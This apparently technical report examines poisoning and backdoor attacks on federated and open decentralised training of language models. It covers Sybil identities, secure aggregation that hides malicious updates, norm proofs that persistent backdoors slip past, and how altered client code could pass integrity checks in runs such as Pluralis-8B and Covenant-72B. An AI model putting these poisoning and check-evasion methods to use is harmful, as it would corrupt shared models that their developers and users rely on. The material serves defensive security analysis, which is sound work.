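El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow with $\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 10¹² parameters, Δ is then about a million. If one user in a thousand is malicious, the unavoidable error is about 1,000. They quote the square of this error, 10⁶.

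An error of 1,000 is only 0.1% of the length of one user's vector, the same percentage as the attackers' share. Its effect depends on the length of the honest users' average. If honest users mostly agree, that average is nearly a million long and an error of 1,000 hardly matters. If their updates mostly cancel and leave an average of length 1,000, the attackers can cancel it out completely. The argument therefore depends less on model size than on El-Mhamdi and colleagues' premises about the data. They had in mind models that learn from the public's messages, searches and posts. Open pretraining, in which strangers contribute computing power and the organiser supplies the text, fits those premises only in part.

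**Users generate the data.** Accurate models need more text than anyone can verify, so developers use what the public writes, including the web text in open runs. In a run such as Covenant-72B, the organisers choose and assign that text, so joining the run doesn't let anyone add to it. But falsehoods already on the web reach honest participants too, and no aggregation rule can remove what honest updates have in common.

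**Accuracy requires very large models that memorise their data.** Open pretraining does not weaken this premise, since open runs such as Covenant-72B also train large models.

**Users differ fundamentally.** People complete "my name is" or "vaccines are" differently, and collecting more data from each person would not remove the differences. This premise suits a keyboard model trained on phones, but it mostly fails if every participant receives a random portion of the same collection of text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be made secure when participants have similar data, most of them are honest, and each has enough data. They consider such similarity unrealistic for most large models because they treat each participant as a source of data. The problem would return if an organiser gave one participant only French text and another only computer code.

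**Each user has little data, and language has many rare cases.** With m examples and noise of size σ in each of d parameters, a participant's gradient is typically $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$ away from the true one. This also applies to open runs, since Covenant-72B's 72 billion parameters far outnumber the examples in a batch. Two honest participants with different portions of the same text will send different updates. More computation shrinks this difference, unlike one caused by participants holding different kinds of text, and four times as much text per update halves it. But rare cases skew the noise, which makes medians and similar rules less accurate.

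**Secure training is at least as hard as finding a secure average.** El-Mhamdi and colleagues support this with a learning problem whose solution is the average of the users' vectors. It shows that no method can be safe for every possible set of data, but not that a particular training run will fail. They also assume that the coordinator has only the vectors. An organiser of open pretraining also has the text, so it could give the same batch to several participants. They would repeat each other's work, but their correct answers should agree apart from small numerical differences. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier work had overcome heterogeneity when the server holds all the training data, and name volunteer computing as a typical case.

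The impossibility argument is therefore strong for a model that learns from millions of different users and much weaker for open pretraining. Attacks that hide in noise remain a threat in open pretraining, and each attacker has more influence because the runs are small. With one attacker in an average of 15 updates, the number Gauntlet used, the minimum error is 1/14, or 7%, of Δ, compared with 0.1% in the example with one malicious user in a thousand. Assigning similar text keeps the honest updates close together, which reduces the effective Δ, but the size of the reduction depends on the noise in language-model updates. The accuracy figures above come from small image classifiers, so they don't establish how large the reduction would be.

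## When privacy hides the updates from inspection

Krum, the trimmed mean and trust scores all require the coordinator to read each participant's update. In federated learning, secure aggregation often prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates, which is all that plain averaging needs. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed a secure aggregation protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) because a phone's update to a keyboard model can sometimes reveal individual words its owner typed. The protocol also hides malicious participants' updates from the coordinator.

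### Masks that cancel in the sum

In the earlier example, A, B and C had pseudo-gradients of 6, 3 and −3, which add up to 6. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as hours on a clock do at 12. Then 1,006 counts as 6, and 997 stands for −3.

Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts the mask from its own. Suppose A and B agree on 400, A and C on 750, and B and C on 200.

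| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +400, +750 | 156 |
| B | 3 | −400, +200 | 803 |
| C | −3 | −750, −200 | 47 |

The coordinator adds 156, 803 and 47 and gets 1,006, which counts as 6. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel. In general, participant u with update $x_u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

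where $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that u and v share and R is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. The coordinator can't work backwards from 156, 803 and 47. Updates of 100, −100 and 6 would have produced the same three messages with different masks, and so would any other three updates that add up to 6.

A real update needs a separate mask for every parameter. To avoid exchanging long lists of masks, each pair of participants uses public-key cryptography to agree on a short seed, which both expand into the same list of random-looking numbers.

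Phones often drop out midway. If C disappears before sending anything, the coordinator has 156 + 803 = 959 instead of 9, because C's masks of 750 and 200 haven't cancelled. To prepare for this, each participant splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives them to the others. Once enough of the remaining participants send their shares of C's key, the coordinator can reconstruct the two masks and subtract them.

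This creates a new risk if C is only slow, because if its 47 arrives after the coordinator has learned its masks, the coordinator can work out that C's update was −3. As *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains, each participant therefore adds a second mask known only to itself, and distributes shares of that mask to the others too. For every participant, the others reveal either the private mask (if its message arrived) or the key behind the pairwise masks (if it didn't), but never both.

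Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that about a thousand participants with a million parameters each would have to send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. But every participant exchanges masks with every other, so the number of exchanges grows with the square of the number of participants, N. In a later version, SecAgg+, each participant exchanges masks with only a few others, which reduces the server's workload from the order of N² to N log N, according to *DisAgg* (2026).

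### What the coordinator can no longer check

Suppose C is malicious and uses −69 as its update. It sends 981 instead of 47, and neither number looks suspicious. The total becomes −60, so the shared weight moves from 10 to 30 instead of 8.

The coordinator can still test the new model if it has test data, but *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that the coordinator may not have any. Even with test data, it would probably miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. If it does notice damage, it can't tell which participant was responsible. Asking participants to clip their own updates doesn't help, because a malicious one can ignore the request.

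A participant can also cheat on the masks. If C subtracts a number other than the one it agreed on with A, the masks don't cancel and the total is wrong. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

RoFL lets the coordinator enforce a size limit on updates that it can't read. Each participant sends a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the number, and the sender can't change it later. For a parameter w with total mask r, the commitment is

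$$(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r})$$

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying the participants' commitments adds the exponents, so the first part becomes $g^{\sum w}h^{\sum r}$. The masking protocol gives the coordinator $\sum r$, which lets it remove the factor with h and keep $g^{\sum w}$. Recovering an exponent is normally infeasible, but here the sum is small enough to find. The coordinator uses the second part, $g^r$, to check that the masks add up as they should.

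The participant also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. The simpler version limits each parameter separately. To limit the norm, the participant also commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit squared. The participant still has to prove that every parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps around and a large parameter's square can count as a small number. If numbers wrap around at 1,000, for example, the square of 500 is 250,000, which counts as 0.

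Lycklama and colleagues measured the cost with 48 participants running on cloud servers. The table shows seconds per training round.

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | With norm proofs | With spot checks of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 20 |
| Photographs, small network | 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 38 |
| Photographs, larger network | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 | 131 |
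| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 | 1,114 |

The norm-proof times for the two larger models are extrapolations. The proofs also increased network traffic, to 36 or 37 times that of secure aggregation when they covered the norm and 24 or 25 times when they covered separate limits.

Spot checks save time because the coordinator chooses which parameters to check only after participants have committed to all of them. If an attacker exceeds the limit in 0.5% of the parameters, a random check of about 3,700 has about a one in a hundred million chance of missing the attack. An attacker who changes a single parameter would usually escape detection, although a huge value would show up in the total. Spot checks work only for limits on individual parameters, since one unchecked parameter can push the sum of squares over its limit.

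The upload size and computing time are a serious obstacle on phones. For 262,000 parameters, a participant on a weak machine had to upload 75 megabytes and spend 514 seconds on norm proofs. If both grow in proportion to model size, a model with ten million parameters would require almost 3 gigabytes and more than five hours per round.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) made the check more flexible by letting the coordinator publish any test that it can write as a series of additions and multiplications, such as a norm limit or a comparison with an update computed on public data. Participants verify each other's updates. Each one splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the test, into shares for the others. The shares reveal nothing unless the number of participants who pool them exceeds the number the system assumes to be malicious. The others compute on their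 shares, and the coordinator combines their answers with an error-correcting code, so a few false answers don't change the result. This works if fewer than about a third of participants are malicious.

With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round to train a digit classifier that was as accurate as one trained without an attack. But the standard speed tests used updates of only 1,000 parameters. Each participant's work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and it quadruples when the number of participants doubles if the share of attackers stays the same.

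EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues with the rest. RoFL can also discard an update whose proof fails, but if the masks don't add up, it has to abandon the round and start again with other participants. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this kind of response to stop training altogether.

### What a proved limit leaves open

Suppose the coordinator in the example requires each participant to prove that its update lies between −10 and 10. C can't prove this for −69, so it can't make the shared weight jump to 30. But C can send −10 with a valid proof, because the proof covers only the update's size, not its direction. The sum is then −1, and the shared weight moves from 10 to about 10.3, away from the 8 that honest training would have reached.

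Requiring participants to prove that their updates stay within a norm limit has the same weakness as ordinary norm clipping: it stops model replacement but not attackers who return every round. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one malicious participant among the 30 or 40 in each round and a limit of 1.5 times the median norm. When the attacker targeted common inputs, such as by trying to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones, the backdoor worked less than 10% of the time. For European-style sevens, which few honest participants had in their data, it worked 50% of the time after 75 rounds. Making the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds.

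The attack also worked when the attacker trained honestly on mislabelled examples, so even a proof that the participant had computed its whole update correctly wouldn't have stopped it. Proofs of this kind, which a later section covers, require far more computation. Lycklama and colleagues consider persistent attacks unlikely on phones, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the devices to take part often enough. That argument doesn't apply to a group of hospitals in which every member contributes to every round.

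A stricter test can also check direction. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has participants prove that their models are close, in both distance and angle, to one that the server trained on clean data. It shares the weaknesses of FLTrust, and both depend on how well the server's data represent the participants' data.

### Splitting trust between servers

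Checks take less computation if two servers share the work and don't collude. A can split its update of 6 into 412 and 594, which add up to 1,006, or 6 modulo 1,000, and send one number to each server. Either number alone is random. The servers can add up the shares they hold and jointly test an update without reconstructing it. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* applies this idea to training with malicious participants. One server keeps the model, and the second must stay independent of the first.

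ELSA, published in 2023, is a faster system of this type that limits the norm of each update. *AlphaFL* protects more strongly against malicious parties and takes 25 to 79% longer than ELSA, but sends less data. These percentages aren't directly comparable with RoFL's, which are measured against a baseline with no protection against bad updates, because ELSA already includes some protection.

Finding a second operator is harder. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, call the arrangement unrealistic because an independent company would have to do as much computation as the first, which makes sense only if it wants the model too. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set this up even with an outside non-profit organisation.

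### Showing the totals of small groups

A coordinator could instead run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This resembles the bucketing method described earlier, except that the coordinator never sees the individual updates in a group. Larger groups give more privacy, but one attacker can corrupt the average of its whole group.

If a share p of participants is malicious, a random group of s contains no attacker with probability $(1-p)^s$. Taking the median of group averages works only if more than half of the groups are free of attackers. When 1% of participants are malicious, that holds on average for groups of up to 68, but at 10% the groups can have at most six members. A total over six people hides much less about each of them than a total over thousands. If five of the six work with the coordinator, they can subtract their own updates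 from the total to reveal the sixth person's update.

(Some protocols use groups for a different purpose. Turbo-Aggregate, which *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) describes, divides participants into groups to reduce communication.)

### What Google's keyboard does now

Google has since moved the computation off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for Gboard that relies on trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program is running. Phones used to compute gradients, which Google hid with techniques such as secure aggregation. They now encrypt their training data and upload it once. A key service, also running in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only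 to programs that Google has listed in a public log. Those programs train the model and release results with added noise.

Daly and colleagues report practical gains from the new system. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, with stronger privacy and no measurable loss in typing speed.

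They present the design as an advance in privacy and efficiency and don't report tests against malicious phones, but it also changes what such a phone can do. Because Google's servers compute every update, an attacker can no longer send one scaled a hundredfold and has to rely on false training data. The noise and limits that protect privacy also restrict how much any one person's data can change the model, although this restriction is less effective when many phones collude. The server also controls how often it uses each upload, which makes persistent attacks from a few phones much harder. Over 5,000 rounds of training the English model, no phone contributed more than three times, compared with eight in the old system.

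The published program could, in principle, also compare individual updates and discard outliers inside the protected hardware, without showing the updates to Google. That would largely resolve the conflict between privacy and inspection, but only for people who trust the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted environments have security limitations. They have so far trained models of up to ten million parameters, and expect much larger ones to need GPUs inside the protected system.

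Some systems that use trusted hardware still let participants compute their own updates. In Papaya, an earlier system from Meta that Daly and colleagues describe, phones compute the gradients and protected servers only combine them. A malicious participant can therefore submit any update, unless the servers check it.

### When the training data are public

Open pretraining runs such as Covenant-72B mostly avoid the conflict between privacy and inspection, because they train on public text and participants can share their updates openly. Anyone can measure an update's size, compare it with others, test its effect on the model, or re-examine it if a problem appears later.

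Hiding updates while proving their size would also be impractical at that scale. If RoFL's norm proofs kept growing in proportion to model size, one update with 72 billion parameters would take about 16 months to prove on the faster of the two test machines and would fill about 20 terabytes. The conflict between privacy and inspection returns if an open run trains on participants' own private data. Publishing updates also makes it easier to imitate or copy honest ones.

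## Fake identities and who is allowed to join

Robust aggregation rules withstand attackers who make up fewer than half of the participants, but a coordinator can only count identities. In the earlier example, four honest participants sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, one attacker sent 50, and the median was 1.1. If the attacker registers under four more names and sends 50 from each, the coordinator receives nine updates and their median is 50. This doesn't violate the median's guarantee, which covers only a minority of attackers, because the attacker now controls five of the nine identities.

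In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Microsoft researcher John Douceur, and refers to a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The paper explains why the attack is so hard to prevent without an authority that everyone trusts.

### Why messages don't prove that two parties are distinct

Douceur considered machines that know each other only through the messages they send. Each machine can create a cryptographic key and sign its messages with it, which lets the others check that two messages came from the same party. But they can't tell whether two keys belong to different parties, because anyone can generate a thousand keys in seconds.

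If no trusted authority certifies identities, participants have to test newcomers with a task that one machine can't do as well as ten. They might demand fast replies to many messages, storage of a large amount of unique data, or the solution to a computational puzzle. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass under ρ names (rounded down). If the weakest honest participant has one GPU, a company with 50 of them can pass as 50 participants.

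Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. If the test is an hour-long puzzle that newcomers solve when they arrive, one ordinary machine can solve it 1,000 times in six weeks and keep all 1,000 identities.

If participants share the work of testing newcomers by accepting anyone whom q existing participants vouch for, q attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. Even one weak attacker can obtain several identities if honest participants run their tests at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of q. With 100 honest participants and q = 5, it obtains 20.

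Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests. He considered both conditions unrealistic in a large system.

Model training makes the timing problem easier. Organisers need computation in every round, so they can require each identity to do its own share of the work each time. This prevents an attacker from collecting identities one after another, and the work used as a test also contributes to training. Unequal resources are still a problem because the owner of a cluster can do the work of many people with one GPU each.

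### Approval, accounts, hardware and money

The simplest answer is for the organisers to decide who can join. A group of hospitals can check that each member exists and sign a contract with it. Prime Intellect, the company behind the 2024 run INTELLECT-1, also controlled the hardware. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could contribute only by renting H100 GPUs that the company had selected, through its own platform, for about $20 an hour. This kind of approval is effective but slow, and it means strangers can no longer join freely.

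Requiring an account leaves the account issuer to keep out fake identities. If a new account needs only an email address, an attacker can create one with very little effort. Requiring a phone number or an identity document makes this harder, but honest volunteers must give up their anonymity.

A manufacturer can build a secret key into each chip, and a coordinator can then accept only one identity per chip. This makes the manufacturer the trusted authority. The scheme prevents software on one computer from imitating a thousand phones, which is the attack Cao and Gong assumed. However, one party can still own many chips.

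Organisers can also require a deposit or a fee for each identity. If 20 honest participants each put down a $1,000 deposit, an attacker needs $20,000 to match their number, and gets it back if nobody proves misconduct. A registration fee of the same size costs the attacker $20,000 even if the attacker is never caught. But every honest participant also pays $1,000, so a fee high enough to deter a rich attacker may keep out most volunteers.

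A system can also use stake to weigh participants by their deposits instead of counting them. An attacker who splits $10,000 among ten names then has the same influence as under one name, so Sybil attacks become pointless. But attackers must now own less than half of the deposited money, rather than make up fewer than half of the participants, for the system to meet its security condition.

### Updates that look too similar

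FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, needs neither an authority nor a fee. It assumes that Sybils working towards the same goal send similar updates, while honest participants differ because their data do. The coordinator adds up everything each participant has sent so far, giving a total $H_i$ for participant i, and computes

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j\neq i}\, \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

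As in FLTrust, the cosine measures how closely two directions agree, so a participant whose direction nearly matches another's gets a weight close to zero. The coordinator then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and stretches the differences between them so that any rescaled weight below about 0.38 becomes zero. A further adjustment protects honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil.

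This rule needs no limit on the number of attackers, because it cancels out identical Sybils whether there are two or ninety-nine. Fung and colleagues reported that it was better than earlier defences at stopping Sybils from planting backdoors or flipping labels, but they acknowledged that it doesn't stop an attacker who uses only one identity.

A lone attacker can also benefit from the rule if honest participants are similar to each other. Suppose ten honest participants have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and an attacker has a similarity of 0.1 to everyone. The rule initially gives each honest participant a weight of 0.1 and the attacker a weight of about 0.99. Rescaling and stretching then reduce the honest weights to zero, so only the attacker trains the model.

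This is a serious risk when participants train on random portions of the same public text. Each honest update then has a shared part of length s, which reflects what the text has in common, and random noise of length σ. If the shared part keeps roughly the same direction, it outgrows the noise in the running total, just as a small constant bias does. After T rounds, the similarity between two honest participants is about

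$$\frac{T s^2}{T s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Honest participants look more like Sybils the longer they stay. If the noise is ten times as long as the shared part, the similarity between two of them is 0.01 after one round, 0.5 after 100 and 0.9 after 900.

Attackers can also make their Sybils' updates look different from each other. Suppose an attacker wants to push the model by (1, 0) using two Sybils. If one sends (1, 5) and the other sends (1, −5), the updates have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but their average is (1, 0). Limiting the size of updates weakens this trick. If the coordinator shrinks both updates to length 1, their average is only about (0.2, 0), but an attacker with free identities can make up for this by using five times as many.

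FoolsGold therefore suits open pretraining less well than it suits training on phones whose owners have different data. Gauntlet, the scoring system that Templar-1B and Covenant-72B used, instead checks for copying by comparing how much an update improves the model on the participant's assigned text with how much it improves the model on other text.

### Checked work before influence

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for open groups with no central server. The protocol assumes that every participant holds the whole model and can read all the training data, so any participant can repeat another's work.

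At the start of each step, shared random numbers determine which batch of examples each participant must use. The participant computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that commits the participant to that result. It then cuts the gradient into as many pieces as there are participants. The first participant collects everyone's first piece, the second collects everyone's second piece, and so on. Each uses centred clipping to combine the pieces it collected, then sends the result to the group. No participant has to receive everyone's full gradient, so the traffic per participant stays close to that of ordinary averaging.

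A participant that combines pieces could announce a false result. The others can detect this because centred clipping stops changing only when the clipped differences add up to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right) = 0$$

In the earlier example, with updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 and a clipping limit τ of 0.5, the rule settled at v = 1.175. The clipped differences between the updates and v are −0.275, −0.175, −0.075, 0.025 and 0.5, which add up to zero. If a dishonest participant announced v = 1.3 instead, the clipped differences would add up to −0.5.

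Each participant knows only its own difference, and publishing all the differences in full would take too much traffic. So after the result is published, the group draws a random direction, and each participant publishes only the length of its difference along that direction. These lengths must also add up to zero. A false result almost never passes this check, because whoever produced it didn't know the direction in advance.

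An accomplice could publish a false number to make the sum come out right, so the protocol also needs audits. After participants commit to their gradients, a joint random draw picks some participants as auditors and others as targets. An auditor repeats its target's computation on the same batch and compares the result with the published hash. The auditor does not compute its own gradient for that step, so auditing takes compute away from training.

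If an auditor reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the computation. The group bans the target if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false. Some disputes leave no evidence. If A complains that B never sent its piece, for example, nobody else can tell who is lying, and the group bans both. An attacker can use this to remove an honest participant, but only by losing one of its own identities, so attackers who start as a minority remain one.

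Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol with 16 participants, seven of them malicious. The participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and, in a separate test, ALBERT-large, a small language model. The attackers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps, then began attacks that included flipped labels, gradients with reversed signs, and the Little Is Enough and inner-product attacks described earlier. Audits removed the attackers, and training recovered.

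Seven attackers out of 16 is 44%, far above the 10% for which Karimireddy and colleagues proved that centred clipping works. Clipping only had to contain the damage until audits led to the attackers being banned. If there is one audit per step, every attacker cheats in every step, and malicious auditors never report anything, the group would need about 37 steps on average to ban all seven. An attacker that cheats in a single step has less than a 4% chance of being caught, although clipping limits what it can achieve in that step.

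Banning an attacker is useless if they can return at once under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore proposed a trial period in which a newcomer computes gradients for a set number of steps, and the group audits these gradients but leaves them out of the average. Each newcomer's batches depend on its identity, so an attacker can't submit the same work under two names. An attacker with enough hardware for three participants can keep up at most three identities.

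The trial ties the number of identities to computing power, so the protocol withstands attackers who have less than half of the group's computing power, but it doesn't establish that identities belong to different parties. It also addresses the main weakness of momentum in open groups, which was that participants could easily discard a bad history, because starting again under a new identity now takes more computation. But the experiments tested the audits in a fixed group, so they don't show how well a trial period would hold back a well-funded attacker.

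The protocol suits small models better than it suits current open runs. Participants in Covenant-72B sent an update only once every 30 steps, so an auditor would have to repeat all 30 to check one update. Different types of GPU also produce slightly different numbers, so exact fingerprints don't match. In Pluralis-8B, no participant outside the company held the whole model, so an auditor would first need the weights for the right stage.

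### How Agora admits participants

Pluralis, the company that built Agora and trained Pluralis-8B with it, chose a central gatekeeper. Avraham and colleagues describe this server, the Authorizer, as the single authority that decides which machines may take part. It can make four kinds of check:

- **Capability:** the machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection.
- **Integrity:** it runs an unmodified version of Pluralis's program.
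- **Reachability:** the other machines can connect to it.
- **Accountability:** it has logged in, so Pluralis can bar it later.

Contributors log in with an account at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* explains that the account's token is used only to identify the contributor. According to Pluralis' *Advanced*, each machine also has its own cryptographic key tied to the account, and one account may run up to five machines at a time.

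That cap applies to each account rather than each person. Pluralis' *Agora Client* tells newcomers to sign up with Hugging Face and verify an email address, so someone with ten email addresses could run 50 machines. In Douceur's terms, the Authorizer is a trusted authority, but it certifies only that a key belongs to an account, not that each account belongs to a different party. An attacker would still need suitable hardware for each machine unless they could fake the capability checks.

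The Authorizer admits machines gradually, because each time one joins, the network must reorganise the directory machines use to find each other. It rejects newcomers if the run is full. It also assigns each newcomer to a part of the model, which makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate its machines on one part.

When the Authorizer admits a machine, it signs a credential that contains the machine's identity, its public key and an expiry time. When two machines connect, each checks the signature on the other's credential. Each then makes the other sign part of the exchange with its private key, so a stolen credential is useless without the key. The machines do this without contacting the Authorizer, so it can't slow down training. Credentials expire quickly, so Pluralis can expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

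#### Could altered code get in?

The integrity check is the most important of the four for preventing sabotage, and the hardest to make reliable. Avraham and colleagues state that the Authorizer verifies the program, but their description of it gives no method. A common approach is for the program to send a fingerprint of its own files. The machine's owner can defeat this by writing a program that sends the expected fingerprint while running different code, or by changing the code after the check.

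Agora's contributors can alter the code, because they download the source and can install it by hand on machines they control completely. Protected hardware, like the kind Google now uses for its keyboard, could prove which program is running, but Pluralis's joining instructions don't require it. They recommend an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that lacks this protection. Unless Pluralis has an additional safeguard, a competent attacker could probably pass the check with altered code. The check would still stop accidental changes and outdated versions.

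Credentials prove who is connecting, but not what the machine computes. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no privileged channel for confirming that an admitted machine does its work. Pluralis watches the run through a separate program, the Health Monitor, which compares the machines present with the admission records and accepts reports on training progress only from machines entitled to send them. These checks catch intruders and forged reports, but not an admitted machine that sends bad weights.

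New machines joining Pluralis-8B also spent 500 steps with no influence on the average. For the first 400, a machine received other machines' weights without training. For the next 100, it processed real batches, but its weights were still left out of the average. At the run's usual speed of about 170,000 tokens a second, the 500 steps took about seven hours.

Agora's hours-long delay for newcomers resembles the trial that Gorbunov and colleagues proposed, but its purpose is to bring outdated weights up to date, and nobody checks the newcomer's work during it. The delay slows an expelled attacker's return under a new account, but an attacker that waits still gets full influence. Agora then combines the machines' model weights with a weighted average rather than a robust rule, so one admitted machine could be enough to do harm. Each machine's share of the average depends on how many examples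 it reports having processed, and an altered program could exaggerate that number.

Pluralis limited the damage in other ways. For the first 5,000 steps it admitted only its own machines. Afterwards it kept four of its own machines in every part of the model that was open to contributors, and ran the first and last parts entirely itself. Only its machines computed averages, so contributors could send false weights but couldn't falsify the combined result directly. Avraham and colleagues justify this last rule by saying that an unreliable contributor might disappear halfway through an average.

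### Who could join the open runs

"Open" has meant different things in training runs since 2024. Lidin and colleagues' report on Covenant-72B classifies INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run by Nous Research, as whitelisted. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche as infrastructure that lets anyone take part in training. Nous Research coordinates Psyche on Solana, a public blockchain. Outsiders can inspect the record of a run on a public blockchain, but the organisers can still decide who joins.

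By contrast, the organisers of Templar-1B, the run in which Lidin and colleagues introduced Gauntlet, had no control over who registered or what hardware participants used. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B both ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that charges a fee to register an identity.

CrowdGPT, a community project from 2026, asks volunteers to train a small language model together. The model card for its *Crowd-v1* lists checksums, which are fingerprints that let volunteers confirm they have downloaded the right starting weights, uncorrupted. Checksums don't protect the shared model from harmful volunteers, and the card describes no check on the updates that volunteers send back and no conditions for joining.

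| Run | Parameters | Year | Who could join | Conditions | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 2024 | Approved participants | Rent selected H100s from Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, at admission |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 2025 | Approved participants | Organisers' approval | Nous Research, at admission |
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 2025 | Anyone | Registration on Bittensor | Validators scored updates |
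| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 2025 | Anyone with suitable GPUs | Stake | Validators tested rollouts |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 2026 | Anyone | Registration on Bittensor; at least eight B200 GPUs expected | A validator scored updates |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2026 | Anyone with a Hugging Face account, while places lasted | GPU with 24 GB of memory, 200 Mbit/s, delay under 80 ms | The Authorizer, at admission |
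| CrowdGPT (Crowd-v1) | 657 million | 2026 | Volunteers | None on the model card | No check on the model card |

CrowdGPT's model card also gives 502 million parameters, but the layer sizes it lists add up to 657 million. Pluralis-8B was the longest of Pluralis's open runs so far. *What is Agora?*, by Pluralis, lists it at 531.8 billion tokens of text, compared with 36.6 billion for Node0-7.5B in September 2025 and 62.4 billion for Pluralis-13B in September 2026.

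Of the four larger permissionless runs, Templar-1B, INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B let strangers join easily and then judged their work. Pluralis-8B checked machines before admitting them but was much less able to judge their work afterwards. The first approach can tolerate Sybils, as long as each fake identity has to produce good work to gain any influence. The second depends on admitting the right machines, and Pluralis-8B had a weak basis for doing so because accounts were free and altered code could probably pass its check.

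### Is a run that needs eight B200s open?

Participants in Covenant-72B needed no approval, which is what its organisers mean by "permissionless". But few individuals own even one B200, which is a datacentre GPU. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each, eight cost $768 a day, or about $23,000 a month. Participants could earn some of this back in cryptocurrency, but they had to pay for the hardware first and had no guarantee of a good score.

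Clark's estimate of about 160 chips corresponds to roughly 20 participants with eight GPUs each. In practice, therefore, almost no one except companies and well-funded enthusiasts could join Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B required far less hardware, and most of its 330 contributed machines used consumer GPUs. Unlike Covenant-72B, however, it had a geographical limit. According to the current instructions, Agora routinely rejects machines outside North America because their connections take too long, and an ordinary home connection may be too slow to upload.

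High hardware requirements make Sybil attacks more expensive, provided that each identity has to do its own work. To create as many identities as Covenant-72B had honest participants, an attacker would need another 160 B200s, which would cost about $15,000 a day at $4 an hour per GPU. That would deter a prankster, but it is a small sum for a government or a large competitor, and the attacker would earn rewards as long as its updates scored well.

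Raising the minimum number of GPUs per participant further wouldn't necessarily make a takeover more expensive, because an attacker has to match the total computing power of the honest participants. If they have 160 GPUs together, the attacker needs about 160, whether the minimum is one GPU or eight. A higher minimum can even favour the attacker, because it tends to reduce the honest total. When the minimum is eight, volunteers with fewer than eight GPUs can't take part and an honest company with 15 counts as only one participant, while an attacker can buy GPUs in exact multiples of eight.

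## How volunteer computing checked its results

After a stranger joins a run, the coordinator still has to check whether the stranger does the work. Volunteer computing projects have faced this problem since the 1990s. They split a large calculation into small tasks and send them to home computers, whose owners usually receive points instead of money. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations, had about a million active participants at its peak. distributed.net broke ciphers by trying every possible key.

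### What participants faked

*SETI@home* (2025), a paper by the project's team, gives several causes of wrong results. Some computers made errors because their owners ran them too fast or too hot, some versions of the program had bugs, and some volunteers hacked the software to get credit for tasks they hadn't done. Credit only determined a volunteer's rank on public leaderboards, but people cared about their rank, and some bought powerful computers just to run the project.

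The early disputes were about speed. MIT's *The SETI@Home Protocol*, a set of seminar notes from March 2000, says that modified versions of the program ran faster but less accurately, and that Microsoft had released its own version to improve its ranking. SETI@home asked the distributors to stop. It couldn't filter out the results because the server couldn't distinguish a patched program from the original. In December 1999, project staff member Matt Lebofsky complained that the author of one patch refused to make it identify itself, according to Patch-free-Processing's *SETI@home Quotations*.

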